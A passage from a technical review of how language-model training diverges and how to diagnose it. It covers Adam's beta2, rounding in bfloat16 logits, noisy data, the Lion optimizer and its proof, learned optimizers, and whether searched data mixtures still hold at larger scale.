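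The largest test used a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens. The loss spiked multiple times with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and lower values consistently made spikes less frequent. The team examined one spike in detail, between steps 14,250 and 14,400. Gradients in some layers shrank before the spike, and $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ passed the limit as the spike began.

Changing $\beta_2$ gives better evidence than matching curves, but $\beta_2$ affects the whole of training, so fewer spikes don't prove that the lag caused each one. The formal proof covers only a single weight, and the team says that tracking curvature takes a lot of compute well above 200 million parameters. A low $\beta_2$ also doesn't always prevent spikes, since the largest *K2-Horizon* model used 0.95 and still spiked hundreds of times. The gradient norm gave little warning in that run, but it doesn't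 include $v_t$, so it can't show whether the optimizer is dividing by an outdated average.

A lower $\beta_2$ can even make spikes more frequent. In the 2026 blog post *Optimization 4*, Liu reduced the problem to a two-weight model that learns to square a number. Adam spiked about every 250 steps, and between spikes its average of squared gradients shrank by a factor of 0.999 per step. Liu's tentative explanation is that each spike inflates the average, and the next spike comes once the average has shrunk back. If so, each spike inflates the average by about 28%, and a larger $\beta_2$ should lengthen the time between spikes, as Liu observed. Both findings could be right, because a larger $\beta_2$ delays the point at which steps become too long but also slows the correction once they are. Which effect is larger may depend on the model.

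### Rounding errors in the output layer

Chen and colleagues used $\beta_2 = 0.95$ throughout, and many of their models still failed. They mainly study late divergence, which they call a "time-bomb spike" and attribute to drift in the output logits combined with rounding error.

The final layer of a language model holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. For every training example, the gradients of these rows add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the labels each sum to one. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by its own $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, which depends heavily on how often the token occurs. The updates no longer cancel, so the average row drifts and the average logit drifts with it.

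This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the model computes its logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values are farther apart at larger magnitudes. The gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. Chen and colleagues give the example of two logits, 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Shifting both by −1,025 gives −1,025 and −1,024, which both round to −1,024 in bfloat16, so the two tokens get equal probabilities.

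To test this account, the team trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the output layer. The table shows how many of five runs failed at each peak learning rate. "Mixed" means the layer computes in bfloat16 but stores its weights in 32 bits, and a dash means the study reports no result.

| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
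| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| Mixed | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| bfloat16 only | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but those runs stayed stable, so logit growth alone did not cause the failures. Rounding must have contributed. Before each failure, the difference between the bfloat16 logits and the same logits recalculated in 32-bit grew by orders of magnitude.

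Chen and colleagues also stopped the drift by using momentum without division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ for the output layer and AdamW everywhere else. The logits hardly grew and the runs didn't fail. Two older remedies also worked in this test. One penalizes large logits in the loss, and the other subtracts the average row after every step. All three kept the rounding error small. Correcting a known numerical error in the loss calculation was less effective. With the whole output layer in bfloat16, it delayed the failures, but all five runs still failed.

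*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that a language model's average logit after 100,000 steps was 498 when the loss was computed in 64-bit precision, compared with 183 in 32-bit. The paper suggests that rounding had been holding back a drift caused by the uneven frequency of words. This seems to contradict the rounding account, but the paper changed the precision of the loss and measured how far the logits grew, while Chen and colleagues changed the precision of the output layer and measured whether training failed. Higher precision did not stop the logits from growing in either experiment. It is uncertain whether rounding causes divergences at ordinary learning rates, since Chen and colleagues raised theirs to produce failures and acknowledge that their findings may not carry over.

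### Attention logits and noisy data

The attention layers also compute logits. These measure how well each token's query vector matches another token's key vector and determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. If one logit grows very large, the model attends to a single token and training becomes unstable. In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues showed that high learning rates cause this growth even in small language models, and that a large enough attention logit early in training predicts divergence.

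Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, reproduced this result and tested whether bad data produces the same symptoms. They trained some 540-million-parameter models on clean text at high learning rates, and others on text with random tokens inserted, at a lower learning rate. They ran each setting with 20 seeds and chose the ranges so that similar shares of runs diverged in both groups. None of the 20 runs on clean text at the lower learning rate diverged, so the inserted tokens must have caused the failures on the noisy text.

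The largest attention logit at step 1,000 distinguished divergence caused by high learning rates from divergence caused by noisy data. With high learning rates, runs diverged in settings where the logit exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, runs began to diverge above about 1,800, and the logit never reached 4,000, even when all 20 runs failed. Both thresholds held for larger models and for a mixture-of-experts model. Normalizing the queries and keys, a standard remedy for growing attention logits, prevented every noise-induced divergence, even when 70% of the tokens were random.

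These thresholds are specific to this setup. Wortsman and colleagues had put the threshold for high learning rates at 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of longer runs. The thresholds also apply to settings rather than to individual runs, and some runs above them stayed stable.

The noise experiments also show that data can make a model unstable over time, as well as trigger a spike in one that is already unstable. Chen and colleagues removed single batches from the training of an already unstable model, while Zhang and colleagues spread noise through all of the training text. When a run with noise throughout its data fails, skipping the batch at which it failed would leave the rest of the noise in place. The same could happen if a search has picked a data mixture with a large share of poor text, even if no single batch stands out.

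### What remains disputed

Each of these studies reproduces a failure and prevents it, but none establishes how often its mechanism occurs in large production runs. Chen and colleagues normalized queries and keys in every run, so attention-logit growth is unlikely to explain their divergences, which shows that training failures have more than one cause. Several causes could act together in a production run, and Bai and colleagues expect that the loss landscape and the optimizer's averages both contribute at large scale. Both change in Liu's small model, where curvature rises during training while the optimizer's average shrinks.

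Researchers also disagree about which measurement should count as a warning. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports that in a small transformer trained with gradient descent, several curvatures were 5% to 14% above the limit of $2/\eta$, while the curvature along the actual step stayed at the limit. An alarm based on the largest curvature would have gone off during normal training. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' preference for the curvature along the gradient, but that measure has not yet been tested on large models.

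It isn't clear that engineers should prevent every loss spike. Bai and colleagues classify spikes as neutral, benign, malignant or catastrophic, but say that telling them apart precisely is still an open problem.

### Applying these diagnoses to other optimizers

The researchers made these diagnoses by measuring averages, logits and rounding errors, and didn't need to know why Adam's designers chose its formula. But they knew what to measure because they had worked out the consequences of Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. Lion, the optimizer found by program search, keeps no average of squared gradients, so engineers can't debug it by checking whether that average is lagging.

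A diagnostic rule for one optimizer can fail on another, even one that people designed and whose purpose they explained. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers with Muon and calculated the preconditioned curvature as one would for Adam. The curvature rose above the usual limit and stayed there, but the runs did not diverge, so an engineer applying the rule for Adam would have raised a false alarm. The researchers suspect that Muon's updates rarely point in the directions of highest curvature, but they did not test this, and Muon's real stability limit is unknown.

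*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Muon without momentum in language models of up to a billion parameters. In plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss with one weight, several signs of instability coincide. When the curvature is exactly $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a step leaves the loss unchanged and the next step exactly reverses it. With Muon, some steps left the loss almost unchanged even though successive updates were far from reversing each other. In models with 22 million and 130 million parameters, raising the learning rate partway through training could increase the loss at first and still lead to a lower validation loss at the end. Someone watching only the loss might have rolled back such a run after the initial increase.

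To predict when an optimizer will become unstable, it helps to know the mechanism behind the instability, which somebody has to work out from the update rule and check by experiment. This applies to Muon as much as to an optimizer that a search selected for unknown reasons, because knowing why people designed Muon does not tell an engineer when it will become unstable.

Without an analysis of the optimizer, an engineer can still switch one part of the network to a simpler optimizer and see whether the failure disappears, as Chen and colleagues did with the output layer. They knew which layer to try because they understood how Adam's division affects it. Without that understanding, the engineer might have to try one layer after another, and each attempt could require a long training run if the failure appears only late in training.

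## Mathematical analysis of optimizers found by search

A search can return a formula as short as Adam's, but no designer can explain it, so researchers have to analyze it afterwards. How much they can explain depends largely on whether the search produced a few lines of algebra, a neural network or a structured program.

### How a search result became Lion

The search in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* began with 1,000 copies of AdamW, each written as a short program. In every cycle it drew two programs at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or changed one statement in the copy. The copy then replaced the oldest program. It scored programs with small training runs that took at most 20 minutes on one chip. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but many computed the same thing, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed a training run.

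Good scores on these small tasks often did not carry over to larger ones. In half of 50 searches, results on larger tasks began to decline early while the search score kept improving. The researchers therefore retested promising programs on progressively larger tasks and dropped those that did worse than the baseline.

The winning program was hard to read. By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect on its output. Software could remove these automatically, and the researchers then simplified the rest.

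| Part of the program | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the gradient and take its arcsine | Removed | Results were no worse without it |
| Divide the averaged gradient by the root of its own square | Replaced with the sign function | The result is the same |
| Take the hyperbolic cosine of the update | Removed | The next step overwrites the result |
| Blend gradient and history twice, with constants 0.899 and 1.109 | Replaced with one average, with constant 0.99 | Roughly equivalent |

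The last change was an approximation. Multiplying the two constants gives an average that keeps 99.7% of its old value at each step, so it covers about 330 steps, compared with about 100 for Lion. Lion is therefore similar but not identical to the program that won the search, and some of its details come from the people who edited that program.

### The update rule

In the notation used for AdamW above, one step of Lion is

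$$u_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \left( \operatorname{sign}(u_t) + \lambda\, \theta_{t-1} \right)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$ by default. The sign function turns each entry of $u_t$ into +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is exactly zero). Lion keeps one running average where AdamW keeps two, so it needs less memory. Because the two constants differ, the current gradient counts for about 11 times as much as the one before it, while the average still has a long memory.

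Lion's steps are usually longer than AdamW's at the same learning rate, so it needs a smaller $\eta$. The decay per step is $\eta\lambda$, so keeping it the same with a smaller $\eta$ requires a larger $\lambda$. An engineer who moves from AdamW with $\eta = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ to Lion with $\eta = 10^{-4}$ would need $\lambda = 1$.

The researchers also suggested that Lion works because the sign function adds noise, which helps the model generalize. As evidence, they pointed to an image classifier that had a higher training error with Lion than with AdamW but was 2% more accurate on new images. The result fits their explanation, but other differences between the two optimizers could also have produced it.

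### What the later proof establishes

Lion came out in February 2023, and its paper already reported that Google was using it in a production model for search advertising. In October of that year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, gave the first account of what problem it solves. With weight decay $\lambda$, Lion minimizes the loss subject to a limit on every weight:

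$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\theta_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \ \text{ for every weight } i$$

The limit is easiest to see in a form that *LionMuon* (2026) uses for optimizers of this kind. Rearranging Lion's update gives

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\, \theta_{t-1} + \eta_t\lambda \left( -\frac{\operatorname{sign}(u_t)}{\lambda} \right)$$

The new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and a point whose entries are all $\pm 1/\lambda$. If a weight is already within the limit, averaging can't take it outside. If it starts outside, then

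$$|\theta_t| - \frac{1}{\lambda} \le (1-\eta_t\lambda)\left( |\theta_{t-1}| - \frac{1}{\lambda} \right)$$

so its excess shrinks by at least a factor of $1-\eta_t\lambda$ per step. This holds for any sequence of gradients, including wrong ones, provided that $\eta_t\lambda$ is at most 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small image classifier with $\lambda = 10$. All its weights were within the limit of 0.1 after about 200 steps.

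It was harder to show that Lion actually makes progress inside the limits, since the loss itself can go up. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as training proceeds. For Lion it has the form

$$E = \alpha f(\theta) + c \sum_i \left( |m_i| - \lambda\, \theta_i m_i \right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $c$ are positive constants and $m_i$ is the average of past gradients with its sign reversed. Inside the limits, every term of the sum is at least zero. The loss $f$ can therefore rise for a while if the sum falls by enough to compensate. In the long run, training approaches points where no small change within the limits would lower the loss to first order, though these points need not have the lowest possible loss.

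The main theorem assumes infinitely small steps and exact gradients of the whole loss, and it replaces the sign function with the slope of a smooth convex function. It also in effect requires $\beta_1 \ge 0$, which every normal setting meets. A separate analysis covers finite steps and the sign function itself. Real training takes finite steps and estimates gradients from noisy batches, so the main theorem doesn't rule out spikes.

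Engineers can use the proof to predict the effect of changing $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ raises the final training loss if the limits exclude the best weights; otherwise, it mainly affects the speed of training. The proof also helps researchers work out the effect of new designs. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies decay only where it pulls in the same direction as the momentum, and the matching Lyapunov function no longer contains the limit. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the argument to help explain Muon, which was designed by people rather than found by search. In Muon, the limit applies to how far a weight matrix can stretch any vector.

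*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that the weights never reach the limit if they start within half of it and $\eta\lambda$ is at most $1/(2K)$ in a run of $K$ steps. With $\eta\lambda = 10^{-4}$, this guarantee covers runs of up to 5,000 steps, far fewer than large pretraining runs take. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), published three years after Lion's release, presents what it calls the first rigorous guarantee for gradients with rare but extreme outliers.

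### Diagnosing a spike under Lion

If the loss spikes in a run with Lion, a lagging average of squared gradients can't be the cause, as it can be with Adam, because Lion doesn't keep one. Before weight decay, every weight moves by exactly $\eta_t$, unless its entry in $u_t$ is zero. With a billion weights and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, each step is about 3.2 long, however small the gradient is.

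The constant step length creates a different problem. Write $s_t = \operatorname{sign}(u_t)$, with $H_t$ the Hessian as before. Ignoring weight decay, one step changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx -\eta_t\, g_t^\top s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta_t^2\, s_t^\top H_t s_t$$

and raises it when $\eta_t$ exceeds $2\, g_t^\top s_t / (s_t^\top H_t s_t)$. As the gradients shrink, so does this threshold, but the step stays the same length. Usually this just keeps the loss from settling, since each weight can overshoot by only $\eta_t$ per step. If the curvature jumps, however, the same small movements cost more. On a quadratic loss with exact gradients and no weight decay, the excess loss from this jitter is proportional to $\eta^2$, so halving the learning rate should cut it to a quarter.

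A single bad batch can also do lasting damage through the momentum. Suppose a weight's gradient is steadily −1 and one batch gives +1,000. The average jumps from −1 to about 9, then closes about 1% of its gap to −1 per step, so the weight takes about 220 full-size steps in the wrong direction. An outlier of +100 would reverse only one step. After the larger outlier, AdamW with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$ would move the weight the wrong way for about 44 steps, all shorter than $\eta_t$. The clip that the researchers removed from the winning program might have limited such outliers, and tests without outliers would not have shown a difference. Clipping the gradient norm, as most teams do, can also limit outliers.

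Weight decay is also worth checking. If a layer is followed by normalization, rescaling all its weights leaves the output unchanged, so a step of fixed length has more effect when the weights are small. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) describes how weight decay can shrink the weights in such layers until training becomes unstable, and derives a threshold for each layer that helps locate the cause. Its test on handwritten digits used plain stochastic gradient descent, but Lion may be at greater risk because it needs a larger weight decay coefficient $\lambda$.

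The output layer could also drift under Lion. Lion's sign function unbalances the updates to the layer's rows more than Adam's division does, because a row with a tiny gradient moves as far as a row with a large one.

| Possible cause | Signal | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too long for the curvature | Curvature along the step rises before the loss does | Resume with half the learning rate |
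| Outlier held in the momentum | A very large gradient, then many weights moving against the current gradient | Resume from before the outlier with tighter clipping |
| Decay shrinking a normalized layer | The layer's weights shrink relative to $\eta_t$ | Lower $\lambda$ for that layer |
| Drifting output logits | The average logit grows, and 16-bit and 32-bit logits diverge | Compute the output layer in 32 bits |
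| Weight decay missing or wrongly applied | Weights beyond $1/\lambda$ whose excess doesn't shrink | Check which weights receive decay in the code |

The last check uses the limit on the weights, and no gradient can make it give a false alarm. The other checks follow from the update rule alone or from experiments with other optimizers, so an engineer could have written most of this list when Lion came out. A controlled study with Lion might show that some of these causes are rare.

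Tuning advice for Lion also conflicts. Its developers found it less sensitive than AdamW to the learning rate and weight decay, whereas *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that results can depend strongly on both. It makes sense to try varying these two settings early on.

### Checking a guess about an evolved formula

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents another optimizer found by search, combining a sign-based update with Adam's terms. The search dropped bias correction, which compensates for averages starting at zero, but kept a learning-rate warmup. The paper suggests that the two may be redundant.

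According to the formula, with a constant gradient and the evolved values $\beta_1 = 0.855$ and $\beta_2 = 0.936$, omitting the correction makes the Adam part of the first step about 43% too short and later steps at most about 14% too long. With the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, early steps would be up to 6.6 times their correct length. The correction is therefore nearly unnecessary for the evolved values, regardless of warmup. But those values come from training runs of just 500 steps, so an engineer may well want to change them. Raising $\beta_2$ to a standard value would bring the problem back, and this risk would not be visible in a search record that contained only scores.

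### VeLO, a rule stored in network weights

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 months of chip time to train VeLO, a learned optimizer. For each weight matrix, a recurrent network takes as input statistics of the weights and gradients, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, and generates the parameters of a tiny network that computes the change to each weight. Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks.

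The team reported that results fell behind those of standard optimizers for models above about 500 million parameters and for runs near or above 200,000 steps. On a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged. The team traced this to activations that grew without bound until they caused precision problems, and adding weight decay fixed it. An 8-billion-parameter model remained unstable even with weight decay.

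The team diagnosed that divergence by measuring the model, without having to work out how the optimizer worked. It could only suggest that VeLO let the weights grow because the task was much larger than the ones VeLO had learned from. That was enough to fix the smaller model but offered no guidance for the larger one.

VeLO also interferes with common debugging methods. It was trained to minimize the loss at the end of training, so the loss may flatten or even rise partway through a healthy run. Resetting its internal state often causes a large spike, as does switching to it from another optimizer mid-run. An engineer who swaps optimizers mid-run to find a fault could therefore create a new one. VeLO must also be given the total number of steps in advance (*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, 2023). When Metz and colleagues compared ways to extend runs on 620 tasks, simply continuing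 past the planned end gave the worst result in 52% of cases.

### Reverse engineering a learned optimizer

Researchers have worked out some of what learned optimizers do. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) studied optimizers that are recurrent networks, which receive only the gradient and keep an internal state. They trained one optimizer on each of four small problems, the largest being a digit classifier with 82,250 parameters.

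They first froze the network's state, varied the gradient and plotted the resulting weight change. In such a plot, the slope is the effective learning rate, a vertical shift indicates momentum, and a curve that flattens at large gradients indicates clipping. They then looked for fixed points, states that stop changing when the gradient is held constant. Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly and splits into separate components:

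$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g + \text{const}$$

Each component $v_j$ is ordinary momentum with its own memory $\beta_j$ and learning rate $\alpha_j$, and $k$ counts the steps. In one optimizer, a single component dominated. The researchers also found learning-rate schedules in two optimizers, and a mechanism for taking smaller steps after large gradients. This mechanism resembles existing methods but works differently inside the network.

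These are real mechanisms, and the plots could help with debugging. An engineer could save the optimizer's state just before a spike and plot how it would respond to gradients of different sizes. But the researchers acknowledged that they did not fully understand how the parts work together, and that they had only correlational evidence that the optimizer treats layers differently. VeLO would be harder to study this way because it has many more inputs and shares information between weight matrices, so a plot against the gradient would show only one slice of its behaviour. Metz and colleagues described learned optimizers as often "even more inscrutable than hand-designed optimizers".

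### More stable learned optimizers

Recent work has made learned optimizers more reliable mainly by giving the network less to control. *Celo* (2025) cut the cost of training them but still learned the step-size schedule, and its conclusion was that they needed more work before production use. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, left the step size to the user. Their network proposes a change for each weight, and ordinary code then rescales the result:

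$$\Delta_t \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_t}{\operatorname{rms}(\Delta_t)}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t \Delta_t - \eta_t \lambda\, \theta_{t-1}$$

Here rms is the root mean square of the entries in one weight matrix. The full version also applies a Muon-style step before rescaling.

The team trained the network for 4.5 GPU hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. The network remained stable when used to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and an image classifier for 50,000 steps. The size of the classifier's weights changed much as it does under AdamW, but changed more irregularly under VeLO. The language-model tests used 32-bit precision to keep rounding problems from affecting the comparison, so they provide little evidence about stability in the 16-bit formats common in large runs.

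Because the rescaling gives every matrix a step of known size, the argument for Lion's limit also applies to each matrix as a whole. Once the root mean square of a matrix's weights is below $1/\lambda$, no output from the network can push it above that value. An engineer can rely on this bound and use it to check the code. But the guarantee comes from the few lines that people wrote around the network, and the direction of each step remains unexplained.

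*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) trains an optimizer to learn from a standard expert optimizer, such as AdamW or Muon, which made training more stable. Optimizers trained this way on tiny image tasks also worked on models with hundreds of millions of parameters, although Muon still reached the lowest validation loss.

### Structured programs written by agents

The small language that Li and colleagues designed for OPTScientist keeps its results readable from the start, with separate lines for settings, stored state, intermediate values and the final update. Its compiler checks, for instance, that operations meant for matrices receive matrices. The search produced RS-MR, an optimizer for the matrices inside a transformer:

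$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, \sigma\!\left( \frac{\cos_B(m_t, g_t)}{\tau} \right)$$

$$\tilde u_t = \frac{\operatorname{polar}(\operatorname{rownorm}(m_t))}{\operatorname{clip}_\gamma(\alpha_t)}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 + 0.3\, \sigma\!\left( \frac{\operatorname{rms}(m_t^2)}{0.1} \right)$$

$$U_t = s_t \odot \sigma\!\left( \frac{\cos_B(\tilde u_t, g_t)}{0.15} \right) \odot \tilde u_t$$

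The optimizer averages the gradients, scales each row to a common size, and applies Muon's matrix operation, written as polar. The function $\cos_B$ measures how well two matrices agree within each block, from −1 to 1, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The $\sigma$ terms in the second and last lines are gates that shrink the update in blocks where the gradients disagree with the momentum or with the proposed step.

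On a 1.1-billion-parameter language model trained for 3,000 steps, RS-MR reached a validation loss of 0.798 bits per byte, compared with 0.803 for Muon, 0.898 for AdamW and 0.920 for Lion. Li and colleagues say it is still unclear why RS-MR beats Muon.

Even without that explanation, an engineer can use the formula to test the stated reasons for its parts. Li and colleagues include $\alpha_t$ to prevent overly large updates. Since a root mean square can't be negative, $\sigma$ returns at least 0.5 here, so $\alpha_t$ always lies between 1.15 and 1.3. Variation in $\alpha_t$ can therefore change the size of the update by at most 13%, which is too little to stop a spike. The compiler would not catch this, because the line is valid code.

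The gates have much more influence. If momentum and gradient are unrelated within a block, each gate settles near 0.5 and the update falls to about a quarter of its size. Noisier data or smaller batches could therefore slow training even if the learning rate stays the same. An engineer could detect this by logging the average gate value. The gates also shrink some blocks more than others. This can increase how far the whole matrix stretches a vector, so the proof for Muon doesn't carry over directly.

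RS-MR trains only part of the model. AdamW still trains the embeddings, output layer and vector parameters, so a run that uses RS-MR can still fail because of AdamW's average of squared gradients. The first step after a spike is to identify which optimizer trains the layer where it began.

Li and colleagues published RS-MR in July 2026, and it has a readable formula but no theory yet, as Lion did for its first eight months. Users of AdamW, which people designed by hand, have waited longer for explanations of some of its failures. How long a short formula goes without a theory therefore depends more on how soon someone does the mathematics than on whether a person or a search wrote it. Learned rules are different, because six years after the first reverse-engineering results, what engineers can prove about Celo2 still comes from the code around its neural network.

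## Whether searched data mixtures and schedules hold at larger scale

A searched data mixture is a list of percentages and a searched schedule is a few numbers, so neither has a formula to analyze, as a searched optimizer does. The case for a searched mixture is that it did well in proxy runs, which used smaller models, stopped sooner and repeated scarce data less often than the large run will. Applying those results to the large run assumes that mixtures keep their ranking as the model and the token budget grow, as *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) states.

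If the ranking of mixtures changes at larger scale, the large run still trains smoothly, but on a mixture that is no longer the best one. The training loss doesn't show this, because it is measured on the mixture itself. Code is usually easier to predict than web text, so adding code lowers the training loss even if the model gets worse at everything else. To detect the problem, an engineer has to compare the run with another one on a fixed set of held-out texts.

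### Choosing a mixture by regression

DoReMi (2023) adjusts the mixture while a small proxy model trains. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes it as a minimax method. Training lowers the proxy's loss, while the algorithm shifts weight towards the domains where that loss most exceeds a reference model's. The large run then uses the resulting weights directly. *RegMix* (2024) instead fits a regression to the results of many small runs, and most later methods take the same general approach.

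Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version that the Allen Institute for AI used to develop its Olmo 3 models. In their main experiments, they divided web text into 24 topics and looked for the best mixture for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Sample mixtures at random around the natural proportions of the data. For $m$ domains, the team recommends at least $3(m+1)$ mixtures, which is 75 for 24 topics.
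2. Train a proxy with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens of each mixture. Measure its loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering.
3. For each task $i$, fit a function that predicts the loss from the shares $p$:

$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i^\top p)$$

4. Find the mixture with the lowest average prediction over the $n$ tasks, subject to a penalty and a cap:

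$$\min_p \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f_i(p) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

The vector $A_i$ has one entry per domain, and a negative entry means more of that domain lowers the loss on task $i$. The penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows as the mixture moves away from the natural proportions $p_0$. The cap limits the run to $k$ passes through any domain, where $N_j$ is the size of domain $j$ and $R$ is the length of the run, both in tokens. Measured as parameters times tokens, the 75 proxies used about 7% as much compute as one run of the larger model.

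Chen, Murray and colleagues found that proxy models with 15 million parameters or more ranked data mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. With 1-million-parameter proxies, the correlation fell to 0.73. *RegMix* had recommended proxies of that smaller size, but when Chen, Murray and colleagues read its public code, they found that its models had closer to 15 million parameters. An engineer who followed the published description would therefore have used much smaller proxies than *RegMix* did.

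Minimizing the fitted function exactly gave the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, but a mixture pulled part of the way back towards the natural proportions did better in the actual 1-billion-parameter runs. This is a common problem when searching over noisy predictions, because the search tends to select mixtures whose predicted loss is too low.

As the team loosened the cap, the share of text about software development rose steadily while the share of literature fell. The team suggests that literature gets a large share under a tight cap mainly because the more useful text has run out. Someone who saw only the final percentages could easily conclude that literature was valuable in itself, and might keep its share the same after the team had collected more software text.

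Some shares in the final mixture may also come from searches over earlier versions of the data. Datasets change during development, and Chen, Murray and colleagues save proxy runs by freezing the ratios among domains that an update leaves unchanged. After five updates, this had taken 74% fewer proxy runs than searching again each time and achieved 95% of the improvement. But an engineer may then have to go through several search records to find where one ratio came from.

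### Searched mixtures against simple ones

Searched mixtures don't always beat simple ones. Chen, Murray and colleagues built a mixture by reusing ratios, and it improved downstream results by 11.6% over the natural proportions, but those are a weak baseline. UniMax is a simple rule that spreads the budget as evenly as possible across domains while limiting how often each one repeats. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), it outperformed DoReMi and a method that adjusts the mixture during training, at both 100 billion and 1.6 trillion tokens.

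*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) compares DoReMi with uniform mixing in three sets of tests. Average accuracy was 41.7% with DoReMi against 40.9% with uniform mixing in one set, 41.6% against 41.5% in another, and 35.4% against 33.3% in the third. The 2.1-point gain in the third set comes entirely from one benchmark, on which accuracy rose from 32.6% to 52.4%. Average accuracy on the other eight benchmarks was slightly lower with DoReMi, and on one of them it was 3.7 points lower.

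The predictor can be simple. *LinMix* (2026) used ordinary linear regression to choose mixtures for a 1-billion-parameter model. The results matched or beat those of *RegMix* and *Olmix* with 24 domains, and were significantly better with 288. A linear predictor has one coefficient per domain, so an engineer can see which domains it predicts will help. The coefficients are more informative than a single score, but they describe the proxy runs and may be wrong for the large run.

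### When rankings survive a change of scale

The evidence is mixed on whether data mixtures keep their ranking as models get larger. *Domain2Vec* (2025) combined two data sources in six proportions and trained models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The ranking of the six mixtures hardly changed with model size on any one validation set, but it differed greatly between validation sets. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) tested 55 mixtures and likewise found that small proxy models ranked them well for loss on one web domain, but the proxies' reliability depended on which loss the team wanted to lower.

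Other studies find that the best mixture changes with scale. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models did best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a mixture calculated for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens beat the one optimal for 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that tiny proxy models become inaccurate for mathematics and code because they train too little to learn either.

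These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the proportions in *Domain2Vec* were 20 percentage points apart, so the best share could move by several points without changing the ranking. A search over dozens of domains makes much finer distinctions and depends on the ranking holding among mixtures that score almost the same.

Even with the model size fixed, the learning rate of the proxies can decide which data wins. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At one common learning rate the original was better, and at a slightly higher one the stricter version was. They explain this by expanding the change in validation loss after one step:

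$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^\top H\, \nabla \ell$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient on the training data, $\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the validation data, and $H$ is the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures whether the training data moves the weights in a useful direction. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at a high learning rate it can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking of two datasets.

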